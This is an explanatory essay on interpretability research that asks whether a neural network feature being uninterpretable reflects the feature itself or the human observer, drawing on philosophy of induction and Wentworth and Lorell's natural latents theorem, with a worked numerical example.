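# Is uninterpretability a property of the learned feature or of the human observer?

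## What it means to call a feature uninterpretable

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns most of its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Interpretability researchers examine the activity inside a trained network and try to describe in words what the network has learned. Sometimes this works well. In other cases the activity follows a pattern that nobody can describe, and researchers disagree about why. The pattern may reflect a coincidence in the training examples, or something real that people have no concept for or cannot perceive. The researchers may also have divided the network into the wrong pieces.

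### Neurons, training and features

A network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Freiesleben explains in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function that sets how strongly it responds. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the brightness of pixels, and later layers take in the responses of earlier ones.

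To train a network, a developer supplies training data, such as correctly labeled photographs, and a training goal, usually a formula called a loss function that turns the network's errors into a number. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights a little at a time to make that number smaller. No step in this procedure specifies that the network should use features such as ears or fur. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed set of training examples perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

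A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that encodes it. Here, a feature is a property of the input to which some part of the network responds, whether or not people have a word for it. That part can be a single neuron or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example from networks that encode words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Some direction in that space evidently represents gender, although no single neuron need do so.

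### How a researcher decides what a feature means

The usual way to interpret a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most, guess what they have in common, and test the guess on new inputs. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe the automated version for language models in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Automation is necessary because a single layer can yield millions of features. A language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes a description, which a language model then uses to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score.

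For images, people often judge interpretability themselves. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the representations of many vision networks into components and showed raters the 64 images that scored highest on each. The raters chose whether the images shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both, or neither. "Neither" counted as uninterpretable. The typical rater agreed with the majority label about two thirds of the time, so the uninterpretable category is not sharply defined.

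A high score shows that a description tracks when the feature is active, but not what the feature does. For part of a network to represent a concept, Freiesleben therefore also requires that removing or altering the part changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. If a unit represents addition, for example, removing it should make the network start failing at sums it could do before.

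Here, a feature is uninterpretable when a given observer, using a given method, finds no description that predicts when it is active. The definition includes the observer and the method because the verdict can change while the network stays the same. One much-cited neuron in an image network responded to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, an apparently arbitrary pairing. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now reads it as a detector of pointy objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. If that reading holds up, the neuron was interpretable all along and the earlier descriptions were poor.

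### Spurious features and uninterpretable features

Whether people can describe a feature doesn't determine whether it is useful, so a feature nobody understands may still be sound. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the wider conditions that matter. The standard example, which Freiesleben takes from earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues, is a network that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow is easy to understand, but the feature fails when a husky is photographed in it.

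| | Easy to interpret | Hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| **Spurious** | Snow, used to recognise wolves | A memorised patch of pixels that happens to accompany one label in the training images |
| **Sound** | The shape of an animal's ear | A real sign of disease in a scan that no doctor has named |

The snow entry comes from the literature, and the other three are illustrations. A medical case belongs in the same cell as the snow. Bell and Wang recount how Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals, and found that a network was responding to a metal token that technicians place on the patient when they take the picture. Both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia varied between hospitals. A doctor could understand this feature and reject it in about a second.

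The two properties are easy to confuse partly because researchers use "spurious" in several ways. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject. In 126 of them, a correlation counts as spurious if it fails to generalise to unseen data, in 104 if it is irrelevant to the task, and in 80 if it is harmful. In 53 papers, or 18%, the standard is human-likeness, meaning that a network should use only the correlations a person would use for the same task. Some papers use more than one standard. On the human-likeness standard, the bottom right cell of the table is empty by definition. The unnamed sign of disease counts as spurious only because doctors do not use it, no matter how many patients it correctly identifies.

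Generalisation is the better standard for this question, but it is a loose one. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely specify the new conditions under which a correlation has to hold, and no correlation holds under all conceivable ones. A feature is therefore spurious only relative to a range of conditions that somebody cares about. A feature also doesn't have to cause what it predicts to count as sound. The brightness of the night sky and the height of the tide rise and fall together because both depend on the moon. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, since neither causes the other, but Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides fairly well from the sky's brightness. By the definition above, the correlation is sound as long as the moon is present in all the conditions of interest.

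### Four explanations and their tests

A feature that resists description could be an accident of training, like the memorised patch of pixels. In that case it should stop predicting the right answer on new data, and it should be missing from other networks that started from different weights or learned from different examples. Mahner and colleagues checked for recurrence by matching components across 162 vision models that differed in architecture, data and training goal. Without that variety, the check proves little, because a dozen networks that all learned from the same photographs of wolves might all rely on snow.

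The feature could also be a concept that people have not learned yet. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, and stresses that the set of human concepts keeps changing. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and hunters of 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts for their work that are now lost. Teaching can test whether a feature is this kind of concept. If people can sort new cases correctly after studying examples and getting feedback, then they were able to learn the feature and just hadn't done so yet.

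A pattern that is permanently beyond human reach would look the same up to that point. It would hold on new data and quite possibly recur in other networks, but no amount of teaching would get people to recognise it. Its differences might be too faint for human eyes, or it might depend on more variables than anyone can keep in mind. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, expect more of this as models surpass human abilities and their features become more abstract and less intuitive to people. This is the hardest of the four explanations to establish, because people may fail to learn a feature only because it was taught badly.

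Finally, the "feature" may be a mixture, produced by dividing the network's activity into the wrong parts. When two features that each make sense share a neuron, that neuron will look senseless. The remedy is to decompose the activity another way and see whether the pieces make sense. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this to one of Anthropic's language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity as a combination of a few components drawn from a very large set. In random samples of 50 neurons and 50 of the new components, the neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

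This last test should probably come first, because a mixture can be mistaken for any of the other kinds. If one network happens to combine two sound features, the next may well combine them differently, so the mixture may not recur and can then look like an accident. Students taught the mixture as a single concept will struggle to learn it, which will make it look beyond human reach. One explanation also need not cover every case, since a single network could contain features of all four kinds.

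### Definitions that settle the question in advance

Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature", and some proposed definitions settle by themselves whether uninterpretability belongs to the feature or the observer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things called features, including single neurons, directions and the nodes of larger circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

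Elhage and colleagues consider three working definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. They find this too permissive because it treats "cat plus car" the same as "cat", while the features that interest them seem more basic and appear reliably across models. The definition also makes uninterpretable features trivially common, since most arbitrary functions of a photograph have no description short enough to be useful to a person.

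Features can also be defined as human-understandable concepts present in the input. This definition fits the examples researchers like to show, but it makes "uninterpretable feature" a contradiction in terms, so no experiment could find one. Elhage and colleagues reject the definition for roughly this reason. If AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, discovered an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first, but it would be odd to deny that the program had found anything.

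Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify, because they keep appearing in capable vision networks. Elhage and colleagues admit that this definition is slightly circular and warn against committing to any definition too early. It allows for features that people cannot understand, but it excludes accidents, because large networks do not reliably develop the quirks of one training run. Bereska and Gavves give another definition, in which features are the units of a representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. That definition excludes mixtures. The broad sense adopted above, any property to which some part of a network responds, allows for all four explanations, but it also counts a good deal of junk as features.

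### Two views of what networks learn

The disagreement over individual features is part of a larger one about whether capable learners tend to end up with the same concepts as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out on the forum LessWrong, holds that they do, because the world has compact summaries. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. Many kinds of learner should therefore use the angle and ignore the atoms, and Wentworth has tried to turn this idea into a formal theory. On this view, most uninterpretable features should be accidents, mixtures or concepts that people could still acquire. The hypothesis does not require every mind to use every concept. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth remarks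 that a prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator would never use the concept of snow. He also allows that some summaries are too large for a human brain, such as the full statistical description of the DNA that trees share, although people can still refer to that description and reason about it. One commenter went further, pointing out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero and suggesting that people today might likewise lack concepts that an advanced AI would find natural.

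The rival position has no settled name, so this report calls it the "enforced-invariance view". An invariance is a representation's indifference to some change in the input. For example, people recognise a friend's face in sunlight and in shade, so their recognition is largely invariant to lighting. On this view, networks form human-like features only where the data and the training goal force them to ignore what people ignore. Elsewhere they can use any cue that lowers the error. The view draws on results such as those in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, where Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a vision network's size and architecture had essentially no effect on how well its similarities between images matched human judgments, while the training data and goal had a much larger effect. If the view is right, many features will be sound, at least under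 conditions like those of training, even though people cannot interpret them. Making networks larger would not remove these features, but changing the data or the goal might. A 2020 conjecture known as the diversity hypothesis makes a related claim about how varied the data need to be.

A position between the natural abstraction hypothesis and the enforced-invariance view is possible. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares shared concepts to the similar body shapes of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which evolved from very different ancestors under similar pressures in similar surroundings. Such convergence can be real and useful but still break down when the architecture or the training pressure changes. The two views differ most clearly on what happens as networks become more capable. Ronge and colleagues note that the prospect of features becoming less interpretable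 in bigger and more complex models contradicts the natural abstraction hypothesis. It is consistent with the enforced-invariance view, provided that nothing in training pushes those models back towards human distinctions.

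## Philosophical arguments about non-human concepts

Freiesleben argues that a task seldom dictates which features a learner has to use, and so rejects a common argument in machine learning that would settle the dispute between the two views. According to that argument, people rely on concepts such as "wheel" or "noun" to classify photographs and understand sentences, so networks that can now do the same tasks must have developed the same concepts. But a network that tells sweaters from shoes could use the shapes that define them, or cues that people also notice, such as pleats and shoelaces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters, which people ignore even though it predicts the right answer well, or an accident of the photographs, such as a background colour.

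The texture matters most here because it is a sound feature that people don't rely on. Freiesleben suggests that other features predict sweaters even better and are easier to recognise from a distance. The texture is therefore a poor example of a non-human concept. Someone who sorted knitwear for a living could presumably learn to use it and explain it to others, which would make it a human concept by Freiesleben's definition. It is harder to say whether networks also use features that nobody could learn to use.

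### What adversarial examples prove

Freiesleben's evidence for non-human concepts comes mainly from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a network get them wrong. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes the best-known case, in which Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. People could not see any change, but a network now labelled the photograph a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Freiesleben argues that such attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all the human concepts and no others.

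The altered images that cause these errors often fool networks with other architectures and training data, and even get the same wrong label. This is hard to explain if the errors come from quirks of particular networks, as researchers first thought. In 2019, experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggested that some of the features behind these errors also help networks classify ordinary photographs.

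Adversarial examples show that networks don't use human concepts the way people do, but this doesn't establish that networks use concepts people lack. In one of Freiesleben's own examples, a credit model approves a loan once the applicant has bought a bird. People understand what a pet is, and the model's mistake is to treat a statistical sign of creditworthiness as a cause. A network can also give a familiar feature the wrong weight. Freiesleben remarks that a panda's shape should outweigh its texture, however gibbon-like that texture may be to a classifier.

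There is also evidence that networks learn generally useful features. Developers routinely take a network trained on one task, adjust it with a little new data, and get excellent results on another. This suggests that some of its features are not spurious, but it doesn't show whether they are human. Freiesleben concludes that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people do not use probably outnumber the ones they do. If so, a network that selects features purely for their predictive value will mostly select non-human ones, as one would expect on the enforced-invariance view. This remains a guess, because nobody has a way of counting concepts.

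### Concepts and their stand-ins

A feature may match a human concept without functioning as that concept in the network. Freiesleben applies this standard to network dissection, a method by which Bau and colleagues compared the image regions that most activate a unit with the regions people had marked as, say, an airplane. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either region. The best published examples scored only about 30%, and a unit needed just 4% to count as a detector. In one network, as many as 37 units counted as airplane detectors. When the researchers later removed units associated with a class, performance on that class fell by only about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

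These figures are evidence against the idea that single units hold concepts. They are much weaker evidence about whether the network as a whole has the concept, which could be spread over many units. Bau and colleagues also got a clearer result from a network that generates images. As they switched off more of the units associated with trees, its pictures contained fewer trees.

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, accepts that units like these can function like a concept but denies that they amount to one. Boge calls part of a network a "functional concept proxy", relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role as a concept would in every task in the set but fails to do so in some task outside it. The image generator also had units that put greyish-violet smudges into its pictures of bedrooms, and the researchers removed the smudges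 by switching those units off. A person who knows what a bed is would never learn that beds go with smudges. Boge infers that the network had learned correlations between patches of pixels and had no concept of a bed.

Boge takes a similar view of adversarial examples. Suppose a fugitive gets past a police officer by putting on a little make-up. It would be likelier that the officer had a sudden memory disorder than an alien concept of faces. But this comparison assumes that the change to the panda is also slight. It is slight to human eyes, and the dispute is about whether human eyes are the right measure. Boge has better evidence in a study by Kang and colleagues, who added simulated snow to images. Heavier snow hid more of the object but was not generally more likely to cause errors. This pattern looks more like the result of fragile correlations than of an orderly concept that people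 lack.

A proxy can still outperform people within its range of tasks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers use the name for networks that succeed through cues that fail elsewhere. In Boge's "Actually Smart Hans Problem", by contrast, a network succeeds on a large and poorly understood body of data through features that generalise well but for which researchers have no concept.

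Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's position, and forced it to pass its information through three units. Although nobody had given the network any physical concepts, one unit came to track the damping and another the spring constant, while the third stayed almost inactive. The researchers recognised the two constants because they already knew which quantities to plot the units against. If physics had lacked a concept of damping, they would have found a unit that was useful for prediction but that they could not interpret.

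Boge thinks the problem is worse with proxies than it would be with real concepts, because a network without concepts cannot convey to people what it has found. This worry is fair for a network that only predicts pendulums. Language models can produce fluent conversation, but they may still be unable to report their own features. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gurnee and colleagues on the representations that can influence a language model's output, which occupy only a specific part of the model's internal activity.

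### Patterns that come from the processing

A feature can also predict well without being a property of the thing people want to know about. Buckner argues that some of the patterns networks detect may be artefacts, meaning systematic and reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. A lens flare in a photograph shows where a light source is and how bright it is, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner also reports reliably getting a migraine aura, a jagged shimmering arc in the field of vision, in a certain forest on a cycling route in Germany, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. At the time, the aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

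None of the four explanations fits artefacts neatly. The same processing will produce them again on new data, so they are not accidents of one training run. Networks of similar design may all have them, so finding a feature in many networks rules out an artefact only if the networks differ in the part of the design that would produce it. Buckner recommends applying many different methods to the same data, but concedes that researchers will not know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features.

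Once people understand where an artefact comes from, they can use it. The pitch of a train's horn seems to change as the train passes, which a naive listener may mistake for a change in the horn itself. Weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed. Whether an artefact helps also depends on the purpose. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, it overshoots near the jump, and adding more waves never fully removes the overshoot. In a recording of the heart, the overshoot may help to separate the phases of a heartbeat, but using it to judge the voltage for a pacemaker could be a serious mistake.

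Buckner suggests telling artefacts from real features by intervening on them. For example, medicine that stopped the migraine aura would change nothing in the forest. Buckner applies the same test to protein folding. He speculates that networks such as AlphaFold succeed through "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain, which people may be unable to grasp. If researchers could use the fingerprints to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that they are more than artefacts. The fingerprints could in principle pass this test without anyone understanding them. Buckner allows that some sciences may have to make do with a weaker test.

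A feature can be real even if people cannot perceive it. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, but many animals have four. A bird with four can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to a person. These contrasts are real differences in the feathers, and they may strongly affect the bird's choice of mate.

### Grue and natural kinds

If a feature can be real without being a human concept, something other than human habit must make it suitable for prediction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman questioned whether anyone can say what that is. An object is "grue" if it is green before some chosen future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because the date has not arrived, also grue. The same observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", yet the two statements predict different colours after the date.

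Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets out Goodman's argument that "green" is simpler than "grue" only relative to a language. Let "grue" mean green before some date and blue after it, and let "bleen" mean blue before the date and green after it. For someone who grew up with grue and bleen, "green" is the complicated word, because it means grue until the date and bleen from then on. In Buckner's account, Goodman concluded that people have no better reason to favour green than its long use in their own practices, which may be a historical accident. On that view, a network with a different history could have features that are as good as human ones but strike people as bizarre.

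Grue is a limited guide to uninterpretable features, however, because anyone can understand it from a one-sentence definition. The harder cases would be features whose shortest translation into ordinary terms is too long for anyone to use. Before the date in grue's definition, no test on emeralds could distinguish a network that had learned green from one that had learned grue. Success on new data is therefore weak evidence of which concept a network has learned when the new data come from the same conditions as the old.

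Philosophers who believe in natural kinds reply that some groupings, such as the chemical elements, exist independently of human goals. *The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (2015) argues along these lines that the riddle leaves out what makes emeralds green. Nothing in the nature of an emerald would turn it blue on the chosen date, so there is no reason to expect the change. A grue-like word with red in place of blue and a suitable date would correctly predict the colour of autumn leaves, because something does cause them to change.

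This reply explains why green works better than grue, but people also have to discover causes by generalising from past observations, and someone who uses grue could describe those causes in grue-like terms too. The reply also has to work for other cases. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that Goodman chose grue only as a minimal example, so solving that one case does not solve the riddle. The realist's case is more useful as a prediction. If some concepts track causes, learners that use them should cope better when conditions change, and very different learners should have reason to adopt them. Wentworth tries to prove a version of this with a theorem on natural latents.

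The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman with the evolutionary argument that green stands out to people because noticing properties like it helped their ancestors survive. Buckner objects that this gives people some reason to trust their own categories but does not show that other categories would fail. Human ancestors never had to predict how proteins fold, for example. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually abandon everyday similarity in favour of whatever features their best theories needed.

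Research on colour words suggests that categories can depend on both the world and their users. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes Zaslavsky and colleagues' finding that the colour vocabularies of different languages closely match vocabularies derived from a mathematical trade-off between accuracy and economy. The languages differed mainly in how many colour terms they had, which Räz attributes to the differing needs of the societies that speak them. When the number of terms changes, the boundaries of all the colours shift. If networks work in a similar way, a network with room for many more categories than a person would draw different boundaries in the same world without being wrong about it. Räz cautions that colours are a special case, because they exclude one another and do not form a hierarchy.

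Convergence between networks and people would favour the realist, but how strongly depends on what the networks were trained on. As Freiesleben notes, human concepts may be social conventions instead of natural kinds. A language model trained on text that people wrote would learn conventions as readily as natural kinds. Networks trained on photographs without human labels, or on physical measurements, are a better test of realism.

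### Methods that look for human concepts

Most methods of finding concepts in a network start from human concepts, which makes it hard to tell whether the network also has non-human ones. Network dissection, for example, can match a unit only to concepts on a predefined list. Räz compares this limitation to Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument in the philosophy of science, according to which the best hypothesis in a limited set may still be false because the set may not include the true one.

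Researchers can look at the images instead of using the list, but then they face what Quine called the indeterminacy of reference, because one region of an image fits many descriptions. Räz suggests that where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Feature visualisation, in which a computer generates an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, has the same weakness, because a person still has to say what the image shows.

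A third method, testing with concept activation vectors, takes a user's examples of a concept and random counterexamples, and finds the direction in the network's activity that best separates them. Freiesleben warns that if basketballs are the only orange objects among the examples, a direction labelled "basketball" may represent the colour orange instead. The method also cannot discover which non-human concepts a network uses, because a person would have to supply examples of them.

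This dependence on human concepts can distort the results in either direction. If a unit responds to an ordinary concept that nobody put on the list, network dissection will find no match and the unit may look uninterpretable. A person looking at the images for a unit that responds to shiny tubes may label it a plane detector, making it look more human than it is. Räz recommends combining methods that work in different ways, on the principle that "truth is at the intersection of independent lies", and testing them on artificial data with labels for the intermediate concepts. Both would help to catch mislabelled human concepts but would do less to reveal non-human ones, because the methods all depend on a person to supply or recognise the concept.

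Automatic decomposition also relies on human assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that each feature is rarely active and corresponds to a direction. They argue that the best explanation of a network always depends on the reader's existing concepts and purpose. An engineer who wants to steer a model can accept a rougher explanation than one who has to guarantee its safety.

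If that is right, whether a feature is interpretable depends on the feature, the observer and the standard of precision. That does not make it a matter of opinion. Whether a ladder reaches a window depends on both the ladder and the window, but people can measure it.

Pierucci and colleagues propose studying features before anyone can interpret them. Researchers can locate a representation, measure when it is active and see what happens when they manipulate it, without being able to say what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions a model makes that have no adequate human concept. They also point out that two separately trained models could converge on the same xeno-representation. Convergence would then not guarantee that people can understand the shared representation, which is a problem for anyone who cites convergence in support of the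 natural abstraction hypothesis.

### Could people understand every concept a network uses?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish "alien concepts", which nobody can effectively translate into human terms, from unfamiliar concepts that people could still learn. Researchers have tried to demonstrate such learning with concepts from a chess program. Interpretability research can handle any number of unfamiliar concepts, but it would fail if alien concepts were important enough to the model's behaviour.

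According to their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, this will not happen. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge and falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms concern what people could understand in principle, given ample time, concise explanations, external memory and other tools. A feature that no current researcher understands is therefore not a counterexample.

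Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for its truth. They argue that interpretability research cannot succeed unless at least the weak form holds, but the principle could be false even if the field needs it. Its main support is an analogy with the theory of computation, taken from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are universal in a similar sense and can understand whatever any comparable mind understands.

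The main weakness of the analogy between computing and explanation is that simulating something is not the same as understanding it. Given enough time, a person could work through every multiplication in a network by hand and learn nothing about why it gives the answers it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves distinguish explanation from compression, noting that a zip file is shorter than the original data but not obviously easier to understand. Universality in computing therefore does not establish universality in explanation, which would require showing that every important computation has an explanation short and clear enough for people to use.

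Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. They argue that it would be a miracle if networks predicted new data so well while their representations corresponded to nothing in the world, so the representations probably do correspond to something. Even if this argument succeeds, it supports the claim that features are real, not that humans can understand them. Artefacts also weaken the argument. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to the position of a lamp, but nothing in the scene exists where the flare appears.

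The formal argument on the other side does not show that any actual network uses an indescribable feature. Pierucci and colleagues observe that an idealised internal state has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some possible distinctions must lie beyond any human description. But a trained network is finite, and its weights and code describe every distinction it computes, though not in terms that help people. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use distinctions outside the human range is a question for experiment.

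A single important feature that people could never understand would refute the strong principle, but failed attempts to teach a feature are not enough to show that people could never understand it. A mathematical disproof is possible in theory. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define the complexity classes, so for now a defender of either the strong or the weak principle could answer any counterexample by saying that the model falls outside the class. Researchers could prevent this by naming the models in advance and measuring how much of their behaviour depends on features that people have come to understand. If that share stayed small despite better teaching, better tools and several ways of dividing up the network, the result would count against the weak principle.

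## Mathematical arguments that different minds share concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Implications and Evidence* distinguishes three. Abstractability is the claim that a summary much smaller than a full description of a system can hold the information about it that matters far away. Human compatibility is the claim that people use these summaries as concepts in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many other kinds of learner use them. The shared xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues imagine would be a case of convergence without human compatibility.

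*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates the idea with a mouse running from a cat. Noise soon drowns out the effects of how the cat's individual hairs move, so the mouse doesn't need to track them. The cat's position and direction have more lasting effects, and a creature with quite different goals would need to track them too.

Chan and colleagues divide the hypothesis further into nine subclaims, two of which bear directly on uninterpretable features. The first is that general-purpose learners can in principle acquire any natural abstraction, unless it is too complex for them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise distinguish the concepts that networks do learn from those they could learn, and count Wentworth's theory among the arguments that learned concepts are universal. The second subclaim is that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. For example, a gear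 has a rotation speed and a temperature, but a learner could also track three times the speed plus twice the temperature. If learners could use any such combination, they could all have slightly different concepts while storing much the same information.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a statistical model of the same environment. Both models cover at least two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of the observables, but they may explain those values with entirely different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Agreeing on the probabilities therefore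 doesn't guarantee that Alice and Bob share any concepts.

The theorem relies on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent given its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a loaded die is an example. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they reveal the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it.

A latent satisfies redundancy if each observable alone is enough to work out its value. For example, any of several small patches in a photograph of a bike may be enough to tell the bike's colour. Exact redundancy is rare in practice, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for a small error ε:

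H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone guessing the result of a fair coin flip.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once someone knows the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one chunk provides practically no information about the motion of molecules in a distant chunk.

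The core of the theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose that either patch of the photograph reveals Alice's latent, so the patches have that information in common. Bob's latent mediates between the patches, which means that it accounts for everything they have in common. It must therefore contain the information about Alice's latent too, and so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. The approximate version is:

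H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The term ε_med measures how dependent the patches remain once Bob's latent is known. The term ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent given one patch, and it counts twice because there are two patches.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice cannot have this guarantee without redundancy. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including X₁ itself, because X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once it is known. He may use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so X₁ alone must determine her latent, and so must X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Since the set-up already requires both agents' latents to mediate, Alice can guarantee translation if and only if her latent is natural.

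The proof of necessity depends on a very strange Bob, whose concept is a raw patch of the image. Real people and networks probably differ from one another less than that, so they could share many concepts that the theorem does not guarantee.

### A worked example

Suppose a camera takes half its photographs by day and half at night. A patch on the left of each photograph is bright by day and dark at night, except that a lamp or a shadow reverses it 1% of the time. A patch on the right behaves in the same way, and its errors are independent of those on the left. Alice's latent is a single bit that records whether it is day or night. Bob may use a different latent, but suppose that it leaves no dependence between the patches unexplained, so that ε_med is 0. After seeing one patch, Alice is 99% sure of the bit, which leaves her with this much uncertainty:

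H = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

The bound is therefore about 0.16 bits. No matter how Bob explains the match between the patches, his latent almost completely determines whether it is day or night.

Now suppose that a speck of dirt appears at random in half of the left patches and doesn't affect the right patches. The left patch shows whether the speck is there, but the right patch leaves a full bit of uncertainty about it. Bob doesn't need the speck to explain everything the patches share, so nothing guarantees that he has a concept of it.

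A relation between the patches can fail the test even more badly. If specks appear independently on both sides, neither patch alone gives any information about whether the two match.

| Feature | Uncertainty given left patch | Uncertainty given right patch | Guarantee for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day or night | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | At most 0.16 bits of uncertainty |
| Speck on the left | 0 bits | 1 bit | None |
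| Whether the patches match in having a speck | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |

"Same" and "different" are clearly human concepts, so failing the test is not a sign that a concept is alien. The result also depends on the choice of observables. If Alice and Bob had two photographs of the same pair of patches, either photograph would show whether the patches matched.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that the majority could go either way. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

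### Applying the theorem to uninterpretable features

A single feature of a network only has to be redundant for the guarantee to apply. The other agent's latents have to mediate, but the feature does not, because a mediator determines anything redundant. The guarantee therefore covers more features, but this also means that a feature can be translatable without being interpretable. For example, three times a gear's speed plus twice its temperature is as redundant as the speed alone, since any patch of the gear reveals both quantities. Anyone who knows the speed and temperature can calculate the combination, but a neuron that responded to it might still look senseless.

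Chan and colleagues had already pointed out that Wentworth's earlier results describe all the redundant information at once without dividing it into separate concepts. The same is true of natural latents. Two neurons that store the sum and the difference of two quantities hold the same information as two neurons that store the quantities, so researchers can't use the theorem to tell whether they have divided a network into the wrong concepts.

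More seriously, the theorem assumes agreement on the observables. That assumption fails when a network detects detail that people do not, and such detail can easily be redundant. Suppose an image has one of two equally common fine textures, both too faint for people to see. If a network can identify the texture from one small patch with a 30% error rate, a single patch leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the texture. But if each half of the image contains about 100 such patches with independent errors, either half leaves less than 0.001 bits. If the halves have nothing else in common, the texture is very nearly a natural latent between them. Some of the non-robust features behind adversarial examples could be redundant details like this.

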